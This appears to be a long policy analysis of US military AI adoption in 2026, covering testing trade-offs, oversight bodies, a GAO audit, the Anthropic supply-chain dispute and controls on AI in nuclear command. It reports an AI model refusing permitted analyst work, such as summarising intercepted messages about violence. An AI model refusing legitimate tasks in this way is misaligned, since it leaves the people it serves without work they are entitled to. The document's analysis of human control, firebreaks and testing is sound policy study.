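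Faster American adoption can also provoke a response. A New York Times investigation in November 2026, relayed by the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, drew on more than 100 Chinese studies. Some researchers feared that American AI would find China's nuclear missiles in a crisis and make a first strike look feasible. Others, at the Academy of Military Sciences, expected AI to speed up American nuclear decisions and leave rivals less time to react. Chinese military institutes are now studying whether AI could protect their own nuclear forces. Xi Jinping began enlarging those forces about a decade ago, before most of this technology existed, so AI can't be the original cause of the buildup. But fears about American AI could make him less willing to accept limits on it.

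The third danger is that a bad design becomes hard to remove. Hegseth's memo addresses this for software by requiring modular systems, in which one company's part can replace another's, but lost expertise is harder to replace. A Navy AI program cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, according to The Decoder, though the quality of the new plans is not public. If the Navy then gave the planners other jobs, within a few years it might have nobody who could do the task by hand or notice a bad plan.

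### Can trials be staged?

Supporters of speed reasonably reply that a military can try a tool on one ship, then ten, then the fleet, instead of either waiting or deploying it everywhere at once. The Navy says it will evaluate promising projects before full-scale use. Its chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, told GovCIO Media & Research that pilot projects let the service scale up what works and drop what doesn't.

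Staged deployment works well when failures are common enough to appear in a small trial and minor enough to survive. It helps less with rare failures, which a small trial will probably miss.

Hegseth also included test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". He ordered measurements of how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and future funding will depend mainly on usage and effect. He ordered no measure of failures. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, had 1.5 million daily users in June, according to The Decoder, and would score well on usage whether its answers were right or wrong. The 30-day target also makes testing harder, because the forces could move to a new model before a three-month trial of the previous one ended. NSPM-11, which outranks Hegseth's memo, calls for testing but left the methods to later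 documents.

Some systems can also run in the background, making recommendations that nobody acts on, while testers compare them with people's decisions. This is much safer, but it is a way of waiting, since the forces get no benefit until the trial ends.

### A simple calculation

The choice between waiting and deploying can be written as a comparison of two costs. Let *r* be the cost of each month's delay and *t* the number of months that testing takes, so waiting costs *r* × *t*. Let *L* be the loss if the system fails badly. Without testing, the chance of that failure over the system's life is *p0*. Testing cuts it to *p1*. Waiting is better when

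(*p0* − *p1*) × *L* > *r* × *t*.

All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Patching a network | Advising on a nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each month's delay (*r*) | $2 million | $50 million |
| Months of testing (*t*) | 3 | 24 |
| Loss from a bad failure (*L*) | $10 million | $10 trillion |
| Chance of failure without testing (*p0*) | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance of failure after testing (*p1*) | 5% | 0.05% |
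| Expected loss that testing prevents | $1.5 million | $5 billion |
| Cost of waiting | $6 million | $1.2 billion |
| Better choice | Deploy now | Wait |

The patching tool is the one to deploy at once, even though it is far more likely to fail, because a failure takes down some computers for a day, while each month of delay leaves known holes open to intruders. A short delay for testing may still be worthwhile. If engineers could get the same improvement in under three weeks, the delay would cost less than the $1.5 million it saved.

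For the nuclear adviser, the size of the possible loss outweighs everything else, including a monthly loss from delay 25 times as high. Deploying it in stages would do little to change this, because a nuclear launch can't be kept small in the way that a network manager can limit the first failure to fifty computers.

A supporter of nuclear decision support could object that $50 million a month is the wrong kind of figure, because the tool might prevent an accidental war. Suppose each month without the tool adds a chance *q* of a catastrophe as large as the one the tool might cause. Then *r* equals *q* × *L*, *L* cancels from both sides, and waiting is better only when *p0* − *p1* is greater than *q* × *t*.

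With the table's other figures, waiting and deploying now are equally dangerous when *q* is about 1 in 48,000. The president should wait for the tests if the tool would prevent a catastrophe once in 100,000 months, but should have it now if it would do so once in 20,000 months. The historical evidence is not enough to tell these rates apart. Even if the tool removed all the risk of accidental nuclear war, sixty years without one would have been about 99% likely at the lower rate and 96% likely at the higher.

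### What nobody has measured

For patching, engineers could measure most of these quantities within weeks by testing the tool on a copy of the network and using past outages to estimate the harm from any it causes. The harm from delay is harder to estimate because it depends on how many intruders would have used the unpatched holes, but the Pentagon could start with its records of past break-ins.

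For advice on a nuclear launch, the government controls only *t*. Nobody has measured *p0*, *p1* or *q*, and no test could measure them directly. Testers could count errors in simulated crises, but they would have to guess how often such crises happen and whether a president would follow bad advice.

The calculation also assumes that the rival does not respond. If early deployment led China to put its missiles on higher alert, the resulting loss would not depend on the American system failing, and the formula would leave it out.

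Hegseth's measurements of what a tool does for missions should offer a start on estimating what the military loses by waiting for rules. Estimating the harm from deploying without rules requires a record of failures, like the one the Senate committee's defence bill would create for autonomous weapons.

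## Who checks, and may suppliers set limits?

A record of failures is useful only if somebody outside the programme can read and act on it. Several US bodies can examine military AI, but Congress is the only one that can forbid a use outright, and it relies on the Pentagon for information. Some suppliers have tried to set limits through their contracts, but these are a weak substitute for public rules because a government that dislikes them can buy from someone else. In September 2026 a federal appeals court let the Pentagon go further and exclude Anthropic's products from defence work.

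### What each body can see and stop

| Body | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Budgets, classified briefings and required notices; they can subpoena more | Any programme, if Congress passes a law or withholds money |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | Agency records and officials | Nothing; it recommends |
| Pentagon inspector general | Records across the department, with exceptions for national security | Nothing directly; it recommends and refers crimes to prosecutors |
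| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Test plans and results of designated programmes | Tests with an inadequate plan, and full production until the office has reported |
| Responsible AI Division, inside the Pentagon's main AI office | Mostly what the services and agencies share | Nothing, as far as is publicly known |

Committees are most effective when they attach conditions to funding, for example by holding back part of an office's budget until a report arrives. A letter does not have the same force. On 21 September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that agencies seemed to have put faster adoption ahead of "effective governance", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The senators were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena by themselves.

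The law protects the independence of the Pentagon's inspector general. The Secretary can still block an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies. The inspector general's office, known as DoD OIG, has evaluated how the Pentagon's main AI office governs and buys AI. The evaluation lists two recommendations. Inspectors had verified that officials completed one, and officials had agreed to the other but not finished it.

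The operational test office is the only one of these bodies whose main job is to find out whether a weapon works. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and give up its contractors. He said the office had redundant functions and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Its legal duties stayed the same, so about half as many people now have to judge the same tests. AI makes those tests harder because the software can change between trials.

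### What Congress hears about waivers

The Pentagon has 30 days to tell Congress about any waiver of Directive 3000.09, but only 48 hours to report a sensitive cyber operation. If the Deputy Secretary signed a waiver on 1 March for a drone that hunts missile launchers, the drone could be in combat on 2 March, and the congressional committees might not learn of the waiver until the end of the month.

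The duty to give notice also covers only waivers. No notice is due if a programme decides that its drone is exempt from review or classes it as semi-autonomous. The same could be true if Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board set aside a requirement under its own powers. If the overdue update to the directive dropped the senior review, there would be no waivers to report.

The fiscal 2024 act requires the Secretary to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. If Hegseth has already changed it in an unpublished memorandum, some members of Congress may know.

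### What GAO audited

The Pentagon uses the term "Responsible AI" for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. It adopted ethical principles in 2020. In May 2021 a memo from the Deputy Secretary added six tenets, which cover areas including oversight, testing and monitoring, and a 2022 plan set out 64 lines of work. None of these is an issuance. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's audit, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ that the tenets were in a memo and "not a department instruction".

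GAO published its audit on 14 October 2026. The audit was requested in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

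KJZZ reports that officials from four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) goes further, reporting that no requirements in those four cases matched the tenets. The difference matters because a project that falls short on one tenet is in much better shape than one that ignores all six.

Seven of the ten officials said someone would continuously monitor their system's output once it was in use, and three did not know. A system that worked in tests can fail when an enemy changes camouflage or a sensor ages, and without monitoring, the first sign of failure might be a strike on the wrong target.

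Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. The second answer is more worrying because it is hard to believe that any AI system used in combat or intelligence carries no risk. Those four teams had probably not looked hard enough, unless their projects were at a very early stage, as Czyz said some were.

The other results were better. All ten projects had taken at least one step towards applying the governance tenet. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or had started to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

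### Three people for a whole department

The Responsible AI Division is supposed to help these projects follow the tenets. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. The council through which the services share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four organisations told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems other members could have helped with. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished.

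The Pentagon also moved its AI office down a level in August 2025, so it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. This may make it easier for the office to work with engineers, but it now answers to an official whose job is to develop new technology quickly.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter setting out its members' duties and how often they must meet, and that it address the staffing shortage. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations by email but had carried out neither by 22 October. Although it accepted the one on staffing, officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being reorganised.

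GAO can't make the Pentagon follow its recommendations, but the Pentagon sometimes does. In 2023 it carried out an earlier recommendation on its AI strategy. In a review of the AI workforce, GAO also recommended that the department set a timeline for working out who counts as an AI worker, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. In the October audit, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on GAO's older recommendations, which is the strongest step GAO can take.

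### What ten projects can show

The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. GAO warned that the ten projects it reviewed cannot represent them all. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, four failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of 12% to 74%, or about 46 to 279 of the 378 projects. They did not pick at random, so the uncertainty is greater than that range shows.

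The survey proves that some projects had these problems. Each project came from a different part of the department, so the problems were not confined to one office. If the organisations chose which project to report on, they had reason to pick one that made them look good, in which case the average project would be worse.

The survey is also too old to show whether Hegseth's AI strategy, in which he told everyone to move faster, made oversight better or worse. It ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, five months before the strategy came out.

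It is unclear whether any of the ten projects belonged to the nuclear, cyber or biological fields. The projects that GAO and the press have described find targets, see through camouflage, process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions, and at least one uses AI agents. Cyber Command's project may well concern networks. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency works against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so its project may involve two of the fields. GAO did not survey US Strategic Command, although the Air Force and Navy operate most of its nuclear weapons. The audit therefore provides useful evidence about battlefield AI but very little about the uses that could do the most harm.

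In the survey, the Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the sensitive work is done. The Air Force said that it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of its suppliers' proprietary models. An overseer may therefore have to ask the supplier why such a model failed.

### "Any lawful use"

Companies that sell AI models usually publish rules on how customers may use them, and the Pentagon has to negotiate any exceptions. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy tried to end this by giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's contracts for AI services. It also changed the meaning of Responsible AI, which might once have included following a supplier's safety rules. Under the strategy, according to GAO, Responsible AI involves using models "free from usage policy constraints"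 that may limit lawful military applications.

Anthropic would not agree. The company had a Pentagon contract and had built Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model, for national security work. It accepted most military uses but still barred customers from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but said it had not accepted the offer.

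Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides largely agreed on what the Pentagon would do that year, and their dispute was over who could decide to change it.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. That threat is hard to reconcile with the designation, because it treats Claude as essential to a government that has labelled its supplier a risk.

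### The Pentagon's case and two court rulings

According to an opinion article, PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the Pentagon was concerned that commanders could not be sure Claude would carry out a lawful task when they needed it. The Pentagon did not claim that Anthropic had secretly tampered with the model. The court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. A disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad added to the department's doubts.

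Those refusals are a real problem, but a different one from Anthropic's two limits. If an analyst asks Claude to summarise an intercepted call about a planned bombing, for example, it might refuse because the call describes violence. Neither limit forbids that task. The refusal is a mistake that engineers can fix, and Claude Gov was meant to reduce such mistakes. A ban on autonomous weapons is a deliberate condition of sale, so better engineering would not remove it.

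Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial judge, Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who counts as a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate how it works |
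| Ruling | August 2026: the designation was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the designation stands, by two votes to one |

Lin found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an ABC News report, quotes her decision.

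The appeals court applied a broader statute that did not require it to find bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. It also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, because it thought the Pentagon had acted over the contract terms rather than the company's public statements.

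Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading would protect a supplier that refuses openly but let the government act against one that hides its refusal. The majority answered that a commander whose software stops working has the same problem whether or not the supplier warned him.

In March Anthropic told the California court that it could not switch Claude off or change its behaviour once the model was running inside the government's systems. That claim is disputed, and it bears on both opinions. If it is true, the company could not interrupt an operation already under way. It could still train the next version to refuse more requests, and the department would find out only by testing that version.

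The two rulings can coexist because they interpret different laws, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny.

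### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the designation. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept limits much like Anthropic's. Under the published excerpt, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause adds little on weapons, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. OpenAI also said it would keep running its own safety software and have cleared staff involved, which may do more in practice than the clause.

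The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. Under the contract as reported, the model is not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced the agreements to put AI on its classified networks for what it called lawful operational use, but it did not publish the contracts.

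Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep AI out of any military use for long. But it showed that a large supplier would give up defence business over these two limits, and it may be why competitors put similar, though weaker, wording in their contracts.

### Supplier control under NSPM-11

NSPM-11 turns part of the Pentagon's position into presidential policy. It is meant to stop any company from switching off or altering a system that the military depends on. It also directs officials to buy advanced models from several suppliers, so that losing one supplier would do less damage.

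This rule is sensible in a war, because a company that could disable software during a battle would hold a power that no elected official had given it, and an enemy who broke into the company might get the same power. But the rule does not settle the dispute over limits on use. It does not cover a model that refuses a task because of its original training, since nobody has switched off or altered the model, or a contract that forbids a use, since the contract does not change the software. The "any lawful use" term removes those limits.

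With or without NSPM-11, the Pentagon can end a contract it dislikes, because standard federal terms let the government terminate for its own convenience even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The supplier then loses one customer. The supply-chain designation also affects the company's sales to other defence contractors, which is why Anthropic fought it.

The Pentagon may be slow to learn which contract terms work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases, but the Pentagon's policy did not require this.

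### Should elected governments decide lawful use?

The Pentagon's claim has a strong basis. A firm that makes artillery shells does not choose the targets, and voters cannot remove its directors if they dislike its choices. Limits set by suppliers would also be difficult to manage. If eight suppliers each wrote their own list of forbidden tasks, an officer planning a raid would have to remember which model could be used for which task, and might learn of a restriction during the raid.

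But "lawful" is a much lower standard than it sounds where no law addresses a use. No US statute requires a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine anticipates fully autonomous systems. For weapons, "any lawful use" therefore comes close to "any use the Pentagon allows". Surveillance law has similar gaps. Agencies can often buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed account of millions of people's lives. Much of that might be legal, even though most people would call it mass surveillance.

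The president is elected, so he has a better claim than a company to settle these questions. Congress has a better claim still, because it can make a rule that lasts beyond one administration and applies to every supplier. The argument from democracy therefore supports a statute more than it supports a contract term in a secretary's memo, but Congress has not yet passed a law banning either use.

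The Pentagon also doesn't need to punish a supplier to keep the right to decide lawful use. It could have let Anthropic's contract end and bought a different model. Its best reason for going further is that Claude might be embedded in a contractor's product, where a refusal could disable something the forces need. That reason applies to a targeting system built on Claude, but it is hard to see how it applies to a company that uses Claude to check the spelling in its maintenance manuals.

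### Should a maker refuse tasks it judges unsafe?

Anthropic's claim also has a precedent in engineering. Aircraft makers set limits on speed and load because they know how their products break, and a buyer who ignores those limits acts against the maker's advice. Similarly, the maker of an AI model has seen it fail in ways that a general has not. If the company thinks Claude would too often mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, selling it to identify targets would be reckless.

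This justifies only one of the two limits. Tests can show, at least in part, whether a model picks targets reliably, and a better model might one day pass them. But the objection to mass surveillance is about privacy and power, and a more accurate model would make the problem worse. A company knows no more about privacy and power than anybody else, though it may still refuse to take part, as a printer may refuse to print something he finds repugnant.

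The company also judges its own product. It could be too cautious, and troops could die because they lacked a tool that worked. It could also drop a limit when sales were poor. If it still had enough staff, the operational test office could settle some of these disagreements by testing the model in realistic conditions and publishing how often it chose the wrong target.

Enforcement is the larger weakness. A supplier that cannot see how its model is used inside a classified network must either trust the customer or train the model to refuse. A model trained to refuse will sometimes refuse requests it should accept, as Claude did with the intercepted messages.

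By the four tests, a contractual limit can name a use and set a condition, sometimes more clearly than the directive does. But it binds only those who use that supplier's model, and no outsider can check it when both the contract and the work are secret. When the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's conditions, it changed suppliers, which would not have freed it from a statute.

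## What would have to be settled before wider use?

A full framework for AI in nuclear command would have to answer seven questions in order, because each answer depends on the one before it. For example, governments must decide which tasks the software may do before they can decide how much testing is enough. They could answer most of the questions now. The question about testing is the hardest, because no practical trial can show that software fails less than once in a million real alerts. For the most dangerous tasks, safety therefore has to come mainly from limiting what the software can do.

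| Question | Who could settle it |
|---|---|
| 1. Which tasks are barred, which need approval and which are free? | Congress for bans, the Secretary of War for approvals, nuclear-armed states for a shared ban |
| 2. What must a person know, and how long must she have? | Military doctrine writers |
| 3. What test result is good enough? | The operational test office, using a limit set by the president or Congress |
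| 4. Who must approve again after an update? | The Secretary of War, in a directive |
| 5. What happens when communications fail? | The president and Strategic Command, with an independent review |
| 6. Who reports an accident, to whom and how soon? | Congress at home, governments by agreement abroad |
| 7. What label must AI outputs carry? | The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Director of National Intelligence |

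Interceptors, cyber agents and biological tools raise many of the same questions, but the most detailed proposals are about nuclear weapons. These proposals are also becoming urgent. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

### Barred, approved or free

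Most proposals sort tasks by how much harm an error could do. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), suggests copying the structure of the EU's AI Act, which gives suppliers heavier duties as the risk rises. Regulators could do this even for classified systems.

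Automated nuclear launch is the clearest candidate for a ban. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates automated retaliation as highly risky and advises states to avoid it. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which are not thought to be in operation yet. The ban might also have to cover aircraft and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, because a state could otherwise call its system conventional. This would restrict states much more, since an air force could not let an uncrewed bomber fly conventional raids autonomously if it could also carry a nuclear bomb.

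Maintenance carries much less risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predictive maintenance among the promising uses. Modelling how warheads age is also fairly safe, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, although a badly secured model could leak weapons data.

The proposals conflict over planning, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* also describes as promising. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants to bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets, either for war plans or after a nuclear war has begun. A rule could separate target selection from other planning. For example, it could allow software that checks whether a bomber has enough fuel to reach a base, but prohibit software that chooses which base to target.

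Kimball's main mechanism is the firebreak, an automatic barrier that blocks any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. In his clearest example, AI that helps with warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. An inspector could check this by tracing cables, which is far easier than predicting what a model will do. The Arms Control Association is developing a menu of such measures with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to test their ideas in tabletop exercises on American procedures, then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear-armed states.

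Firebreaks would slow operations somewhat and complicate the Pentagon's plans to link nuclear and conventional command networks. They also don't stop bad information from spreading, because an officer who believes a false alarm can still pass it on by telephone.

Some analysts doubt that a ban on automatic launch would matter much. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government is likely to delegate the decision to a machine. An article in War on the Rocks warns that ruling out machine control does little to prevent unintended launches if militaries add AI hastily and without safeguards. Both are right that a ban would not address the likelier dangers. But it would require little of governments, and Lowther and McGiffin's "dead hand" proposal shows that some strategists do want an automatic mode.

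Su and colleagues expect states to resist blanket bans because AI may give them an advantage. They propose regulating behaviour instead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes one such rule for the United States and China, under which only a human may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that neither government has endorsed it.

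Some officials from states without nuclear weapons had a different objection. They feared that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, such doubts led to the removal of the sentence on nuclear weapons from the American declaration of 2023.

Nuclear-armed states may be closer to agreeing on human control over nuclear launch than their UN votes suggest. Kimball quotes US and Russian reports prepared for the 2026 NPT conference. In its report, the United States promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing a president's decision, so the Trump administration has repeated the core of the 2022 promise. Russia wrote that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role". Neither statement is binding.

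### What a person must know, and for how long

If a task needs a person's approval, doctrine has to specify what makes that approval more than a formality. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The talks on autonomous weapons provide a starting point. According to a 2024 UN report cited by Su and colleagues, states thought an operator needed enough information about the weapon and the situation, and the power to limit the weapon's targets, area and duration, change its mission, and switch it off.

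A warning officer would need a different list of checks from someone approving a shot, because she approves a judgment. If a program sorts a satellite's heat readings and tells her which ones look like missiles, she might need to see which sensors detected the heat, what the program discarded, how often its alarms have been right, and the raw readings. At 30 seconds each, these four checks would take two minutes, so if she had only 90 seconds, she would have to skip one.

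Experiments with planted errors could help to set the minimum time. If officers caught 60% of the errors in thirty seconds, 90% in two minutes and 91% in four, two minutes would be a sensible minimum. If a task could not allow two minutes, officials would have to return to the first question, and could bar the task or let a commander set strict limits in advance, as with automatic missile defences.

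Extra checking would cut into the president's time to deliberate. Blair's timetable gives him seven minutes, so two more minutes of checking would leave five. Kimball would avoid the trade-off by moving away from prompt retaliation. Without a change like that, AI could make the problem worse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that decisions could speed up until people have to rely on AI to keep up.

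Governments may also prefer a vague standard. Su and colleagues report that Russia considers any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" inappropriate, while Britain says involvement will vary with the circumstances. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the same words to justify a different level of autonomy. Doctrine writers don't have to wait for a shared definition, because a national minimum would need no other country's consent.

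### What counts as passing when real events are rare?

The Federation of American Scientists has the most detailed plan for testing. Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write a risk framework. The Pentagon's main AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it. Testers would measure how often a model invents information when given data like those used in service. They would watch tired, distracted or pressured operators use the model, and they would attack it as an enemy might. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that approves trade-offs in the nuclear arsenal.

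The framework names the tests but sets no pass mark. Statistics can show what a given pass mark would require. Let *p* be the chance that the software fails in one trial. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the answer is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to an imaginary warning program that processes 1,000 real events a year.

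| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time with real events | Time at one simulated event a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 4 months | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 years | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 years | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3,000 years | 35 days |

If testers see one failure, the test must grow to about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate.

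Simulation makes the last row possible. It also lets testers try events they could never stage, such as an attack by 200 missiles while half the radars are failing. But the trials have to be independent. If engineers made three million simulated launches by adding noise to 500 recordings, a fault connected with the recordings would have only about 500 chances to appear, so the limit for that kind of fault would be 3/500, or 0.6%.

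Realism limits the claim further. Let *s* be the share of real events that the simulator does not represent, such as the rising Moon that fooled the radar at Thule. The program might fail on every one of them, so the most that testers can claim is

real failure rate ≤ *s* + simulated failure rate.

To estimate *s*, testers would compare the simulator with real events. If they checked 3,000 real events and found none that the simulator could not have produced, the rule of three would put *s* below one in a thousand. Three million perfect simulated trials would then support a claim of about one in a thousand, not one in a million. Getting *s* down to one in a million would take about three million real events, and simulation was supposed to avoid the need for that many. These figures also cover only one program, and Shanahan considers the whole command system beyond any simulation.

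Tests with people are slower still. Fifty crews, each completing 12 trials per shift, could do 3,000 trials in a working week. At 200 shifts a year, they would need 25 years to complete three million trials.

Testers can support a lower failure rate by combining separate checks. If a satellite program and a radar program each fail once in a thousand events, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same event once in a million. About 6,000 trials could support the two individual failure rates, but testers would also have to show that the programs share almost no errors.

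The acceptable error rate therefore depends on what a failure can cause. A system that handles 1,000 events a year with an error rate of one in a thousand makes about one error a year. That may be acceptable if the error only prompts an officer to check a separate radar, but it would be intolerable in a system that could launch a missile. Elected leaders should set the tolerable risk, and testers can then work out how many trials they need.

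The weakest part of the framework is who applies it. Strategic Command would help write the tests, run them and use the systems that pass. The GAO audit found that the AI office is short of the staff it would need. The independent operational test office would be a better judge, though it has lost about half its staff.

### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, proposes that testers accredit each model for specific uses based on statistical scores. No model would get a general "safe for government" approval. If the Pentagon extended this to updates, a new version would keep its accreditation only for the uses in which it still scored well enough.

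Comparing two versions is easier than proving either one right, because testers can run both on the same events and count the disagreements without knowing which answer is correct. If the versions agree on 3,000 events in a row, testers can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than one in a thousand similar events. In that case, the new version's failure rate exceeds the old one's by less than one in a thousand. As before, the result depends on how well the test events represent those the system would meet in use.

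The size of a change could determine who has to approve it. The test office might clear an update that stays within a fixed limit on disagreements, while one that exceeded the limit would go back to the officials who approved the original use. An update that gave the heat-reading program a new ability, such as recommending a response, would create a new task, so officials would have to start again with the first question. The Secretary could replace the vague "substantially differ" test in the updated Directive 3000.09 with such a limit and write a matching rule for decision support.

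The main drawback is delay. Hegseth wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of release, but simulating three million events at one a second takes 35 days. Running ten copies of the test at once would cut that to three and a half days. Officers would still need time to learn how the new version behaves, and adding computers would not shorten that.

Security is the best argument against a slow update process, because an old version may contain a flaw that intruders already know about. An exception for urgent fixes would help if it expired after a few weeks and required keeping the old version ready to restore.

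Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that an agreement made now could stay useful for years because militaries absorb new technology slowly. This answers the broader objection that AI changes too fast for any rule to last. The argument is persuasive for rules about tasks, such as a ban on automatic launch, but less so for test results, because a monthly update could make a result obsolete even if the software's task stayed the same for a decade.

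### When communications fail

Nuclear command rests on what Hays calls the "always/never rule". The weapons must always be usable exactly as ordered, and nobody may ever use them without the president's explicit authorisation. These requirements conflict when communications fail. If software stops when it loses contact, an enemy might prevent an authorised launch by cutting the link, but if it continues, it might act on an order the president has since cancelled.

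Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism, modelled on a commitment that major AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Stopping is clearly the safer default for anything that could lead to a launch. It is less clearly safer for warning, because a program that shuts down leaves officers with less information. The heat-reading program should instead show that data are missing and hand over to people with older tools. It must not treat missing satellite data as evidence that nothing is happening.

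The handover from software to crews works only if the crews can still do the job themselves. To stay in practice, they might have to work one shift a month without the software, which costs money and slows them down on that shift. Otherwise, after a few years, they would no longer be able to take over.

An enemy could also exploit the default. If jamming one link switched off the software that helps a president compare options, Russia would have a reason to jam it. Relying on submarines is a better response to jamming than automatic launch, because submarines can fire later, once the link is restored.

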